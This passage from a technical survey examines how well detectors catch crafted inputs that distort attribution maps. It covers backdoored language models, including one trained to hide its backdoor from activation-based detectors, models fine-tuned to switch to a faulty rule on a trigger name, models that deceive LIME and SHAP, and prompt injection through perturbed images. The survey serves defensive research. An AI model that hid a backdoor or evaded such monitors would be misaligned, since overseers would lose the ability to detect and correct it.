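In an image, the same attack barely changes the rank correlation. When one of $n$ features jumps from last place to first, the rank correlation is $1 - 6/(n+1)$, which is 0.9999 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. If 500 pixels (1% of the image) jump from the bottom of the ranking to the top, the rank correlation is still 0.94, although the top-1,000 overlap falls to 50%. Neither measure detects raw inflation that leaves the order unchanged. Someone looking for inflation should therefore also compare the sizes and shares of individual scores.

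Zhang and colleagues counted a crafted map from their dual attack ADV² as plausible if the region it highlighted overlapped enough with the region highlighted in the original map. They divided the area highlighted in both maps by the area highlighted in either, and used a cutoff of 0.5 taken from object detection. ADV² scored above 0.5 on average for all four attribution methods they tested, so comparing the maps would usually have missed the attack, although comparing the predicted classes would have caught it immediately.

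Anyone who has the exact original can find out whether an input was altered by comparing the two files, without looking at maps. They can also use the original's map instead. Paired comparison of maps is therefore mostly a way for researchers to measure attacks they have carried out themselves.

In practice, the closest available match to the original is often a second recording, such as a repeat scan of the same patient. But the importance maps of two unaltered scans also differ, because random noise alone can reorder the scores. A hospital would have to compare many pairs of unaltered scans to learn how much difference is normal.

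### When the prediction changes, the map must change too

Proposition 1 of Zhang and colleagues is the result, mentioned earlier, that an attack on the prediction must also change the integrated gradients map. It concerns a classifier with two classes. Let $F(x)$ be the probability of the positive class, and suppose an attacker turns a negative input $x$ into an input $\tilde{x}$ that the model labels positive. Then

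$$F(\tilde{x}) - F(x) \;\le\; \sum_i \big| \text{IG}_i(\tilde{x}) - \text{IG}_i(x) \big|.$$

The proof replaces the difference between the two maps with a single map of $\tilde{x}$ that has $x$ as its baseline input. By completeness, the scores in that map add up to $F(\tilde{x}) - F(x)$, so their absolute values add up to at least that much.

An operator, however, would compute both maps from the same baseline input, such as a black image, and their difference is generally not the map that the proof uses. The inequality still holds. Completeness applies to each map separately, and when one subtracts the two equations, the output at the baseline input cancels:

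$$\sum_i \big( \text{IG}_i(\tilde{x}) - \text{IG}_i(x) \big) = F(\tilde{x}) - F(x).$$

Taking absolute values gives the proposition again, this time for the maps that the operator sees.

If an attack raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.95, the scores must change by at least 0.9 in total. That may still be hard to notice, because 0.9 spread over the 150,528 numbers in a colour image averages about 0.000006 per number. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint may be loose, and that an attack can succeed if the change it needs in the prediction is much smaller than the change in the map needed to trigger a detector.

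The proposition gives no useful bound for label-preserving attacks. If the output doesn't change, the left side is zero, and the inequality only requires the map to change by zero or more. In the earlier example of $a + 20b - 20c$, the scores changed by 4 in total although the output stayed the same. If an attack keeps the class but lets the output drift, the minimum change in the map is only as large as the drift.

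There is no such minimum for gradient saliency, which stays the same in a linear model even when the class changes.

### Comparing with a population of clean inputs

An operator who has no original can still check whether a map is unusual. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a statistic that summarises a map in one number. It could be the largest score, the total size of all scores, their spread, or the distance from this map to the most similar clean maps.
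2. Compute the statistic for a set of clean inputs that the model was not trained on.
3. Set a threshold, for instance the value that 99% of the clean inputs stay below.
4. Compute the statistic for each new input and flag the input if it exceeds the threshold.

The choice of statistic determines which kind of inflation the detector can find. In Example A, both slopes grew by a factor of 2.6, which changed the total size of the scores but not the shares, so no statistic based on shares can detect it. An attack can also move importance from one feature to another while keeping the total constant, and the total can't be used to detect that.

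Some crafted maps cannot be detected by any statistic computed from the map. In Example B, the attacker raised the slope for $b$ from 0 to 5 by moving $b$ just past the threshold at 1. But every clean input with $b$ above 1 has exactly the same slopes as the crafted input. If 2% of clean inputs have $b$ above 1, a detection threshold that passes 99% of clean inputs must also pass the crafted one.

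Dombrowski and colleagues' attack, which gives one image the map of another, can cause the same problem on real images. If a picture of a dog is given a cat's map, that map may still be normal for the population as a whole. The operator could improve the detector by comparing each input only with clean inputs of the same predicted class, since the cat's map might look odd among the maps of dogs. That would not help in Example B if clean inputs on both sides of the threshold belong to the same class.

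### How many alarms are real

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is crafted, and a detector catches 95% of crafted inputs and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Among 100,000 inputs, 100 are crafted, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 clean inputs, which is 999. The fraction of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 999} \approx 8.7\%.$$

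So about 9% of flagged inputs are crafted. The flag is still useful, because a flagged input is 87 times as likely to be crafted as one picked at random. Whether that is enough depends on the response to a flag. A specialist may be able to review 1,094 inputs in 100,000, but automatically rejecting them all would discard about ten clean inputs for every crafted one.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Setting a threshold that strict takes a lot of clean data, because with only 1,000 clean inputs the threshold would depend on the single most extreme one. False alarms are much less of a problem when crafted inputs are common. If 1 in 10 inputs were crafted, 91% of the original detector's alarms would be real.

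Many studies report the AUC (area under the ROC curve) instead of a detection rate at a fixed threshold. The AUC is the probability that the detector rates a random attacked input as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A high AUC can still mean a low detection rate at a usable threshold. For example, if the detector's statistic follows bell curves of equal width in both groups, a detector with an AUC of 0.95 catches only half of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and one with an AUC of 0.85 catches 19%.

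### Detectors for wrong predictions

Most early detectors that used attribution maps were designed to find ordinary adversarial examples, which change the predicted class. *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations* (2021) trained networks to reconstruct the gradient maps of clean handwritten digits. These networks should be worse at reconstructing the map of an attacked image, so a large reconstruction error suggests an attack. Against three standard attacks, the average AUC was lowest for the smallest perturbations, where it was still above 0.95 for one attack and above 0.97 for the other two.

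A simpler approach sets a threshold on how widely the scores are spread. Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics*, tried it with gradient saliency on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. They used two measures of spread. The median absolute deviation is the typical distance of a score from the median. The coefficient of the interquartile range is normally the gap between the upper and lower quartiles divided by their sum. In their results, precision is the fraction of alarms that were real and recall is the fraction of adversarial images caught:

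| Dataset | Measure of spread | Flagged if | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Coefficient of interquartile range | below 0.925 | 99.4% | 93.6% |
| Digits | Median absolute deviation | above 0.011 | 82.9% | 82.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Coefficient of interquartile range | below 0.5 | 90.1% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Median absolute deviation | below 0.75 | 99.6% | 93.5% |

The measure that performed better on digits was the worse of the two on CIFAR-10. The median absolute deviation was unusually high for attacked digits but unusually low for attacked CIFAR-10 images, so an operator with only clean data could not have known whether to flag high or low values. Bhusal, Shin and colleagues chose their thresholds after looking at how the values were distributed for both clean and attacked inputs.

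The high precision also depends on how common attacks were in the test. If half of the test images were adversarial, the best result for digits corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 0.6%. At that false-alarm rate, the detector's precision would fall from 99% to 14% if only 1 image in 1,000 were adversarial.

The method did not work with integrated gradients, because the spread of those scores was too similar for clean and adversarial images. It was also unsuitable for images as large as ImageNet's. Bhusal, Shin and colleagues showed the maps to two security experts. One saw little difference between clean and adversarial maps, while the other noticed that the highlighted pixels were more scattered in the adversarial ones. One of them also warned that an adaptive attacker could control the spread of the scores.

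These measures of spread are poorly suited to finding inflated scores, even without an adaptive attacker. Both depend on medians or quartiles, which a few extreme values hardly affect. An attack that multiplies the scores of 1% of the pixels by 100 would leave both measures almost unchanged, unless the operator normalised the map first. The largest score would be a better choice.

### Detectors for backdoors

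A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a rare word, and then predicts a class that the attacker chose during training. Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, present a detector, X-GRAAD, that looks for a single token with an unusually high score. For each token $k$, it computes the attention $a_k$ that the token receives from all tokens, averaged over the model's layers and attention heads, and the length $g_k$ of the gradient with respect to the token's embedding. The statistic is

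$$\psi(x) = \max_k \; (a_k - \bar{a}) \, \frac{g_k}{\bar{g}},$$

where $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{g}$ are the averages over the text. If $\psi$ is above the threshold, X-GRAAD inserts or replaces one or two characters in the most suspicious tokens, so that the model no longer recognises the trigger, and runs the model again.

Das and colleagues tested this on three language models, three datasets and three ways of planting a backdoor. On BERT, the fraction of triggered texts assigned to the attacker's class fell to 0% in all nine cases. An undetected trigger would normally have kept working, so the detector must have flagged nearly all of these texts. The highest fraction was 20%, on the smaller model ALBERT.

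X-GRAAD sets its threshold at the 95th percentile of clean texts for two of the models and at the 65th for ALBERT, so it flags about 5% and 35% of clean texts. If 1 text in 1,000 contained a trigger and the detector caught 95% of them, only 2% of alarms would be real at the first threshold and 0.3% at the second. False alarms do less harm here than in a detector that rejects what it flags, because X-GRAAD alters a character or two of the text, which often leaves the prediction unchanged. They can still lower accuracy on clean texts, which was 81.5% in ALBERT's worst case, compared with 92.4% for two competing defences.

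The factor $g_k / \bar{g}$ is the token's share of the total gradient multiplied by the number of tokens, so it rises with share inflation but not with raw inflation. In principle, X-GRAAD could therefore also detect a crafted text that inflates one word's share. But the other factor is negative for tokens that receive less attention than average. If an attack inflates the gradient of such a token, the product becomes more negative, so the token can't trigger detection.

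A trigger determines the prediction, so its high score is correct even as a measure of contribution. In a label-preserving attack, the inflated word may have little to do with the prediction, so a detector's success at finding triggers doesn't show that it can find such words.

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use a different kind of attribution. They ask how well a set of trusted examples explains the model's behaviour on a new input, and don't score the input's features at all. Their detector works as follows:

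1. Starting from the trained weights, take many small, partly random steps that stay close to the starting point. Each step gives a slightly different version of the model.
2. For each version, record the loss on every trusted example and on the new input. The "correct" answer for the new input is whatever the original model predicted.
3. Correlate the new input's series of losses with those of the trusted examples. A low correlation is suspicious.

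If a model recognises the airplane in an image by its wings, changing the weights slightly should affect its loss on that image and on images of other airplanes in similar ways. If it predicts "airplane" because of a trigger pattern, the losses should change much less similarly.

For image models, Lyons Keenan and colleagues report a rating that combines the drop in the attack's success rate with the drop in accuracy on clean images:

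$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{attack}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{accuracy}}) + 1}{2}.$$

The study's best detector that judges one input at a time had an average rating of 0.93 across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the best competing method. A detector could get a rating of 0.93 by, for example, cutting the attack's success by 90 percentage points while lowering accuracy by 4 points. That is worthwhile if attacks are common, but if they are rare, the 4 in 100 inputs wrongly rejected would far outnumber the attacks. The study also set each detector's threshold to maximize its rating, which an operator couldn't do without knowing which inputs contain triggers.

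On backdoored language models, the new method's AUC was at least 0.98, including on a model that the researchers had trained to hide its backdoor from detectors that use internal activations. On that model, the new method reached 1.00, compared with 0.91 for the best activation-based detector. But it is much slower. With 1,000 versions of a model with 2 billion parameters, it took about 12 seconds to test each text, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors.

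Lyons Keenan and colleagues also tried class-changing adversarial images on one CIFAR-10 model. In a two-dimensional plot of the correlations, these images formed groups separate from the clean ones, which the paper presents as preliminary evidence. It's hard to predict how well the method would detect a label-preserving attack. It might miss the attack, because the detector never computes an attribution map and the model's prediction doesn't change. But the crafted image might make the model use different internal features to reach the same prediction, which could lower the correlation.

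### Detectors for unusual reasoning

Other researchers have looked for models that switch to a wrong rule without any crafted input. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned two language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one set (such as "Alice") and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another (such as "Bob"). They then tested whether detectors given only "Alice" prompts could identify the "Bob" prompts.

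Some of these detectors used attribution patching, a fast way of estimating what would happen to the output if one replaced part of the model's internal activity. For an attention head with activation $h$ and average activation $\bar{h}$, the estimated effect is

$$(\bar{h} - h) \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial h},$$

where $F$ is the difference between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No". This has the same form as gradient times input, with an attention head in place of an input feature. The effects for all heads in a layer make up a list of numbers, and a detector measures how far this list is from the lists for trusted prompts. One of the distances was the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as larger if the trusted prompts vary little in that direction. Another was the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are.

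On average, detectors using attribution patching performed about as well as those using plain activations. With the local outlier factor, the mean AUC on Mistral 7B was 0.850 for attributions and 0.846 for activations. On Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.730 for attributions and 0.762 for activations. The two kinds of detector made partly different mistakes, and in some cases attributions gave a modest signal where activations gave none, but simply combining them did not improve the results.

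Performance depended much more on the task. On arithmetic, the average AUC over all detectors was between 0.86 and 0.97. On the other five tasks, Llama's average AUC was between 0.42 and 0.53, which is about chance. In three of them, Llama had not properly learned the faulty rule, so there was little to detect. It had learned the rule in the other two, but the detectors still failed on average.

EleutherAI, the research group where two of the three researchers work, called the results on Llama discouraging in a blog update. It concluded that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect, and it lowered the priority of further work on them.

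### No test on label-preserving inflation

None of these studies tested its detector on inputs crafted to inflate importance scores without changing the predicted class. A brief search found no detector tested this way, though one may exist. The published detection rates are for wrong predictions, backdoors and faulty rules, and it's unclear whether they apply to these inputs.

A researcher could run such a test without much difficulty by crafting images with Ghorbani and Abid's targeted attack, setting the threshold so that 1% of clean images cause an alarm, and counting how many crafted images the detector flags. The test should also include clean images with random noise as large as the changes made by the attack. Otherwise, a detector that merely reacts to noise would appear to detect inflated scores.

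Some detectors with similar-sounding aims deal with deceptive models instead of crafted inputs. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) shows how such a model can hide its use of race from LIME and SHAP, two methods that explain a prediction by running the model on many altered copies of the input. These copies tend to look unlike real data, so the model can learn to recognise them and give them harmless-looking answers, while still using race to decide about real people. In experiments on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, race ranked as the most important feature in the explanations until the model recognised the copies well.

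Carmichael and Scheirer's detector, from *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022), is designed to catch models built to deceive explainers. It checks whether the model behaves differently on the explainer's queries than on real data. In the problem studied here, only the input is crafted, so there is no such difference to find.

Comparison with clean inputs doesn't work well against a deceptive model either. In the example by Anders and colleagues, the bank's altered loan model hides the importance of gender for every applicant. If an auditor uses this model's maps of honest applicants as reference data, those maps are misleading too, so no applicant's map looks unusual beside them.

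### Contaminated and shifted reference data

Population comparison assumes that the reference data are clean and resemble the inputs the model will receive. A few crafted inputs in the reference data can disable a detector. Suppose an operator collects 1,000 inputs and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest value, for a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the 20 highest values all come from crafted inputs, the threshold falls in the middle of the crafted group, and the detector will miss about half of all similar attacks. With only 5 crafted inputs, the threshold falls among the clean inputs, and the detector still catches all such attacks.

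Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured how contaminated reference data affects their own method, using one backdoored CIFAR-10 model. With clean reference data, the version that compares a test image with each class separately had an AUC of 0.997. This fell to 0.988 when 1% of the reference images contained the same trigger as the attack, and to 0.878 at 5%. Reference images with a different trigger had almost no effect. Strong random noise on the reference images lowered the AUC to 0.717, but a version that averaged over all reference images stayed at 0.985. Fifty clean reference images were enough for an AUC of 0.988.

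Clean reference data can also differ from the inputs a detector receives in use. In Johnston and colleagues' experiments, the trusted prompts were easy questions and the test prompts were hard ones. In a dataset of science questions, this split unintentionally made "true" the correct answer for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" the correct answer for over 99% of the hard ones. On Mistral, the average AUC was 0.52 for this dataset, barely above chance, but 0.91 for a dataset about city populations with a similarly extreme shift. Such a shift therefore doesn't always ruin a detector's ranking.

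A mismatch between the reference data and the test inputs can ruin the threshold even when it leaves the AUC unchanged. The AUC only compares test inputs with each other, so it stays the same if all their scores rise by the same amount, but the threshold comes from the reference data. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution and all new inputs, clean or crafted, score one standard deviation higher than they would if the reference data matched. A threshold meant to give 1% false alarms then gives 9%. With 1 crafted input in 1,000, only about 1% of the alarms would be real, even if the detector caught every attack.

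### Long prompts

Language models are especially prone to this problem, because attribution scores change with the length of the prompt. *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; not the group behind ADV²) tested seven attribution methods, including gradient size and gradient times input, mainly on LLaMA-2-7B. The researchers hid a short "secret message", such as a made-up password, in a long passage of unrelated text and asked the model for it. They then measured how much of the total score went to the system prompt, the secret message and the question, which are the parts that should matter.

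Even in the shortest prompts, more than half of the total score went to the irrelevant text. In prompts of 10,000 tokens, that share was over 90%. Beyond 2,000 tokens, several methods were barely better than giving every token the same score. Much of the misplaced score went to punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of". No one had attacked these prompts, so a high score on an irrelevant word is weak evidence of a crafted input.

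*The Fragile Truth of Saliency* applies the standard of contribution and treats any score on the unrelated text as an error, because that text has no causal influence on the answer. Under the standard of sensitivity, a non-zero slope for an irrelevant word can be correct, since a small change to its embedding may well change the probability of the password slightly.

Irrelevant text's share of the total score can also grow with prompt length even if the methods get no worse at telling relevant words from irrelevant ones. Suppose a prompt has 60 relevant tokens with an average score of 10, and the irrelevant tokens have an average score of 1. With 600 irrelevant tokens, the irrelevant text gets 50% of the total. With 9,940, it gets 94%, although relevant tokens still score ten times as high on average. A reader looking at individual tokens would still find the password, but a detector that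 measures irrelevant text's total share would raise an alarm on nearly every long prompt.

A threshold on the largest score has a similar problem, because a longer text has more tokens that could exceed it. If each token of a clean text has a 0.1% chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, a text of 20 tokens triggers a false alarm 2% of the time and a text of 1,000 tokens 63% of the time. Thresholds for language models should therefore be based on clean prompts about as long as the prompts being checked.

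## Checks that use only the input and the model

An operator without reference data still has the input and can run the model as often as needed. The operator can recompute a suspect map, compare it with other maps of the same input, or change the input and see whether the output changes in line with the scores. A contradiction in any of these checks is useful evidence only if clean inputs rarely produce one.

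### Adding up the scores

An operator can check integrated gradients for completeness by comparing the sum of the signed scores with the change in the output, as Sundararajan and colleagues advise. A mismatch points to a miscalculation, such as too few steps or the wrong baseline input. The check can't reveal an attack, because completeness holds for every input, crafted or clean. The crafted inputs in Example B and in the linear example $a + 20b - 20c$ both pass.

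If the operator uses too few steps, the check can pass a crafted input and fail a clean one. Suppose the operator takes five steps, measures the slope in the middle of each, and accepts errors of up to 5%. The crafted input in Example B passes, with a total of 1.95 instead of 2, while the clean input $(1, 1.5)$ fails, with 5 instead of 4.5. If the operator measures the slope at the end of each step, the crafted input fails too, with a total of 2.96, because the last measurement includes the inflated slope. But a clean input with $b = 1.01$ fails in the same way. With enough steps, all of these inputs pass.

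In Example B, the gradient-times-input scores add up to the output at the original input but not at the crafted one. This gap does not identify crafted inputs, because it comes from the bias term inside the ReLU and is the same for every clean input with $b$ above 1.

### Recomputing the map under noise

An inflated slope may exist only in a small region around the crafted input. If the operator recomputes the map for several copies of the input, each with random noise added, some copies should fall outside that region and give very different scores.

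In Example B, suppose the noise shifts $b$ by up to 0.1 in either direction. The crafted input has $b = 1.01$, so 55% of its noisy copies have a slope of 5 for $b$ and the rest have a slope of 0. The original input has $b = 0.99$, and 45% of its copies have a slope of 5. Both inputs are unstable, so a check for instability would flag both. Averaging the slopes, as SmoothGrad does, gives $b$ a share of 58% at the crafted input and 53% at the original. This removes most of the attack's effect, but the operator can't tell from the average whether there was an attack.

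Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, developed a statistical test for noisy maps called MeTFA. It computes maps for $N$ noisy copies of the input, with scores between 0 and 1, and tests for each feature whether the median score under noise is above a threshold $h$. If the median were at or below $h$, each copy would exceed $h$ with a probability of at most ½. The probability that $k$ or more copies exceed it would then be at most

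$$\sum_{i=k}^{N} \binom{N}{i} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^N.$$

With the default of ten copies, this probability is 1.1% for $k = 9$ and 5.5% for $k = 8$. At the usual 5% level, MeTFA therefore classifies a feature as significantly important if at least nine of the ten scores exceed $h$, and as significantly unimportant if at most one does. It leaves all other features undecided. A clustering algorithm sets $h$ for each image by splitting the scores into a high and a low group.

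In Example B, with the same noise as before, MeTFA would leave $b$ undecided about 97% of the time, both before and after the attack. An operator who treated undecided features as suspicious would again flag both the original input and the attacked one.

Gan and colleagues test every pixel separately and don't correct for the number of tests, because a correction would require many more copies. With ten copies, chance alone could in the worst case misclassify about 540 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. A standard correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of pixels, would need at least 20 copies, all in agreement.

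A second version of MeTFA computes a confidence interval for each feature's median and averages only the scores inside it, so extreme values have less influence than in SmoothGrad. This reduced the standard deviation of gradient scores under noise to about 26% of its original value in a test on 100 ImageNet images, using the network ResNet-50 and 50 noisy copies per map. No one had attacked these images, so the result also shows how unstable ordinary gradient maps are.

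Gan and colleagues then tested the smoothed maps on attacked images. The table shows the average distance per pixel from the map the attacker wanted. The adaptive attacker knows MeTFA's settings and includes the smoothed map in the search.

| Attribution method | Unsmoothed map | Smoothed map | Smoothed map, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.093 | 0.279 | 0.171 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.034 | 0.066 | 0.064 |
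| MASK | 0.145 | 0.167 | 0.165 |

Smoothing moved every map away from the attacker's target. The adaptive attacker reversed 58% of this shift for CAM, but less than 10% for the other two methods. A map of pure noise would also be far from the target, so a large distance doesn't show that smoothing has restored the original map. The attack on CAM and MASK was ADV², which usually aims for the original image's map, so for these two methods a larger distance means less resemblance to the original. Gan and colleagues use MeTFA to stabilise maps and don't test how many attacks it would detect.

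Zhang and colleagues, who introduced ADV², tested a related check called feature squeezing. It simplifies an image, for instance by blurring it slightly, and flags the image if the predicted class changes. One kind of blurring caught about 99% of the ADV² images crafted for MASK and RTS. The researchers then changed the attack so that the blurred image also got the wrong class, and the detection rate fell to 17% for MASK and 3% for RTS. The maps stayed almost as close to the originals as under the first attack. Feature squeezing compares only predictions, so it has little chance of detecting a label-preserving attack.

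### Comparing attribution methods

In Example B, gradient saliency gives $b$ a share of 71% and integrated gradients gives it 2.5%. An operator who computed both maps would notice the conflict. This check works if an attack on one method does not affect the others.

Zhang and colleagues measured how well ADV² carries over from one method to another. They crafted misclassified images whose map under one method resembled the original image's map, then computed the same images' maps under the other methods. The table shows the average distance per pixel from the original image's map. The last column is for ordinary adversarial examples, where the attacker didn't try to control the map.

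| Map computed with | Crafted for gradient saliency | Crafted for CAM | Crafted for MASK | Crafted for RTS | Crafted for no method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| RTS | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

Images crafted for gradient saliency produced maps only 0.04 from the clean map under that method, but 0.22 to 0.24 from it under the other three. This is partly because distances under gradient saliency are small for every attack, so it is fairer to compare attacks under the same method. Under CAM and RTS, these images came no closer to the clean map than ordinary adversarial examples did. Under MASK they came slightly closer, at 0.22 compared with 0.28. Images crafted for CAM carried over partly to RTS, where their distance was 0.13, compared with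 0.22 for ordinary adversarial examples.

An operator without the original image can't compute any of these distances and can only compare the suspect image's maps with each other. But different methods often disagree about clean images too. One common reason is saturation, which flattens the slope at the input but not the slopes earlier on the path that integrated gradients follows. In Example B, the clean input $(1, 1.01)$ produces almost the same disagreement as the crafted one, with shares of 71% and 2.4%.

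The attacks in the table also change the predicted class, and the four methods work in very different ways. Methods are more likely to fail together when they all rely on the input gradient. In Example B, gradient times input gives $b$ a share of 72%, which seems to confirm the 71% from gradient saliency. Baniecki and Biecek describe work by Wang and colleagues (not the group behind the facade model) on attacks that target one gradient-based method and also fool others. The attacks transferred less between methods in networks trained to have smoother gradients. Agreement between two gradient-based maps is therefore weak evidence that either is sound.

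In *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, Rieger and Hansen (2020) proposed averaging the maps of several methods. On a hundred samples, they compared the average with four single methods: gradient saliency, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and guided backpropagation, a variant of gradient saliency. The average had a correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 for the single methods. Rieger and Hansen consider the average the most robust, so lower values are evidently better and the correlation is presumably with the attacker's target map.

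Rieger and Hansen also found, perhaps surprisingly in their view, that an average that includes the attacked method is more robust than switching to a different method. If the attack affected only one method, switching should be safest, so the result suggests that the forgery partly carried over to the other methods. But averaging doesn't detect anything, and it can make a good map worse. In Example B, the average of $b$'s shares under gradient saliency and integrated gradients is 37%, better than 71% but much worse than 2.5%.

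Zhang and colleagues also suggest using several methods together, but they note that conflicting maps are hard to combine and that an adaptive attacker could search for an input that targets all the methods at once.

### Masking the high-scoring features

A masking test replaces a feature with a neutral value, such as zero or black, and checks whether the output changes as much as the feature's score suggests. In Example B, setting $b$ to zero lowers the output from 2 to 1.95, a drop of 2.5%, although the map assigns $b$ a 71% share. Setting $a$ to zero lowers the output by 97.5%. This check gives the clearest evidence so far that the map poorly reflects what the features contributed.

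Clean inputs can also fail this check, so a failure is not clear evidence of an attack. Any clean input with $b$ slightly above 1 fails just as the crafted one does. Inputs with redundant features fail too. Suppose a model's output is $\min(a + b, 1)$ and both features are 1, as in a film review where either of two words of praise would be enough for a positive rating. Integrated gradients gives each feature half the total, but masking either one alone changes nothing. Masking can also make an input unlike anything in the training data, as when pixels in a photograph are blacked out, and the model's response can then be erratic.

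A crafted input can also pass the test. In the linear example, the attack raised $b$'s score from 0 to 2. Setting $b$ to zero lowers the output by 2, which matches the inflated score because that score correctly measures $b$'s contribution.

The best-known use of masking was to detect wrong predictions. Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, computed integrated gradients, masked the pixels with the highest positive scores, and treated a change of class as a sign of an attack. They expected a wrong prediction to depend on a few pixels and a correct one to survive without them. On ImageNet, masking the top 0.4% of pixels had the following effect:

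| Images | Class changed |
|---|---|
| Clean | 33% |
| Four standard digital attacks | 71–97% |
| Visible patches that cause a wrong class | 98–99.7% |

If 1 image in 1,000 were adversarial and the detector caught 97% of these, only 0.3% of its alarms would be real, because it would also flag a third of clean images. Masking only the top 0.1% reduces the false-alarm rate to 18%.

It is safer to check the class after each masking step, as the algorithm of Jha and colleagues does, than to check only the image with the most pixels masked. They argue that checking this one image is enough because masking features with positive scores can't make the prediction change and then change back. This isn't true in general, because masking a feature with a positive score can raise the output. For example, for the output $b\,(1 - 1.5a)$ at $(1, 1)$, with an all-zero baseline input, $b$ has an integrated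 gradients score of +0.25, but setting $b$ to zero raises the output from −0.5 to 0.

Their detector is of little use against label-preserving inflation. It raises an alarm when masking the top features changes the prediction. If an attacker has inflated the scores of irrelevant features, masking them barely changes the prediction, so the crafted input looks unusually robust. A detector for inflation would instead have to raise an alarm when masking a high-scoring feature has little effect.

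### Choosing settings after seeing the attacks

AmI, a similar detector for face recognition presented in 2018, shows how much such tests can depend on their settings. It strengthens the neurons associated with recognisable features such as eyes and noses, weakens the others, and flags an image if the predicted person changes. Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, tried to reproduce its published detection rates of 85% to 98%, but got 19% to 66% with the default settings. They matched the published rates only by tuning one setting, $\beta$, separately for nearly every attack. The original test set contained no clean images, so it could not reveal false alarms.

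Ma and Ye emphasise that lowering $\beta$ from 60 to 5 let AmI detect three adversarial images that it had missed. The change also made AmI flag most of the attacked images that the face recognition model still classified correctly, which Ma and Ye count as benign. AmI flagged 10 of 4,251 such images (0.2%) with $\beta = 60$ and 4,948 of 5,385 (92%) with $\beta = 5$.

They also report that results varied with the operating system and the software framework, but this comparison used at most four images per case.

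### Finding replaced words

For text, it may work better to look for words that an attacker has replaced than for words with high scores. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, use a language model that was built to spot replaced words. Their detector has four steps:

1. The language model estimates for each token how likely it is to be a replacement.
2. The detector masks the five most suspicious tokens.
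3. It runs the classifier on the text with and without the masks.
4. It flags the text if the confidence in the original prediction changes by more than about 0.3.

In one example, an attacker replaced "fraud squad chief" with "hoax battalion leiter" in a news item, and the classifier's label changed from science to world news. Masking the suspicious tokens restored the original label with a confidence of 0.96.

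Zhu and colleagues compared RTD-Guard with GradMask, which masks the tokens with the highest gradient scores. Across three datasets and four attacks, the AUC was 0.965 to 0.989 for RTD-Guard and 0.937 to 0.982 for GradMask, and RTD-Guard scored higher in all twelve cases. They attribute the difference to clean text, where the tokens with the highest gradients often carry the meaning, so masking them changes the prediction and causes a false alarm. RTD-Guard masks the words that fit their context least, which are more often names or rare words and usually matter less to the prediction. When the two detectors masked more tokens, GradMask produced more false alarms while RTD-Guard stayed stable.

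Both detectors have high detection rates at a false-alarm rate of 10%, but if 1 text in 1,000 were crafted, only about 1% of alarms at that rate would be real. RTD-Guard also relies on some reference data, since its language model was trained on ordinary text and its threshold comes from a validation set.

All of these attacks changed the predicted class. In a label-preserving attack, masking the replaced words may barely change the confidence, in which case the fourth step would not detect the attack. The first step could still find clumsy replacements such as "newspaper the delete key", but probably not natural ones such as "hit the delete key". It would also flag the words the attacker changed, which may not be the ones with inflated scores.

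### Finding injected prompts in images

A prompt injection inserts instructions that make a model do what an attacker wants. In a vision-language model, an attacker can do this by slightly changing an image. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Localize and Neutralize*, found that such attacks depend on a small part of the image. The model converts an image into a sequence of embeddings, or image tokens. When they slid a mask along this sequence, the attack failed only when the mask covered one of a few narrow stretches.

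Their defence, Gradient Token Masking, looks for these tokens with gradients and sets the top 5% to zero. The obvious score would be the gradient of the probability of the first word in the model's answer. But this can fail if the attacker's answer begins with the same word as the normal answer, for example "I". For this case, they derive

$$\nabla_{e_j} \log \pi(t_1 \mid y_{\text{adv}}) = \nabla_{e_j} \log \pi(t_1 \mid y_{\text{clean}}) + \mathcal{O}(\varepsilon),$$

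where $e_j$ is an image token, $\pi(t_1 \mid y)$ is the probability of the shared first word given the image $y$, and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the perturbation. The gradient mostly reflects why the model would begin with "I" anyway, and says little about the harmful words that follow.

The $\mathcal{O}(\varepsilon)$ term includes a factor that depends on the model's curvature. If this factor were always small, no slight perturbation could change gradient saliency much without changing the output, so label-preserving attacks would be impossible. The formula therefore explains why output gradients may miss an injection but doesn't prove that they always will.

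Gradient Token Masking instead uses the length of the vector $h_1$ in the model's last hidden layer, just before the first word:

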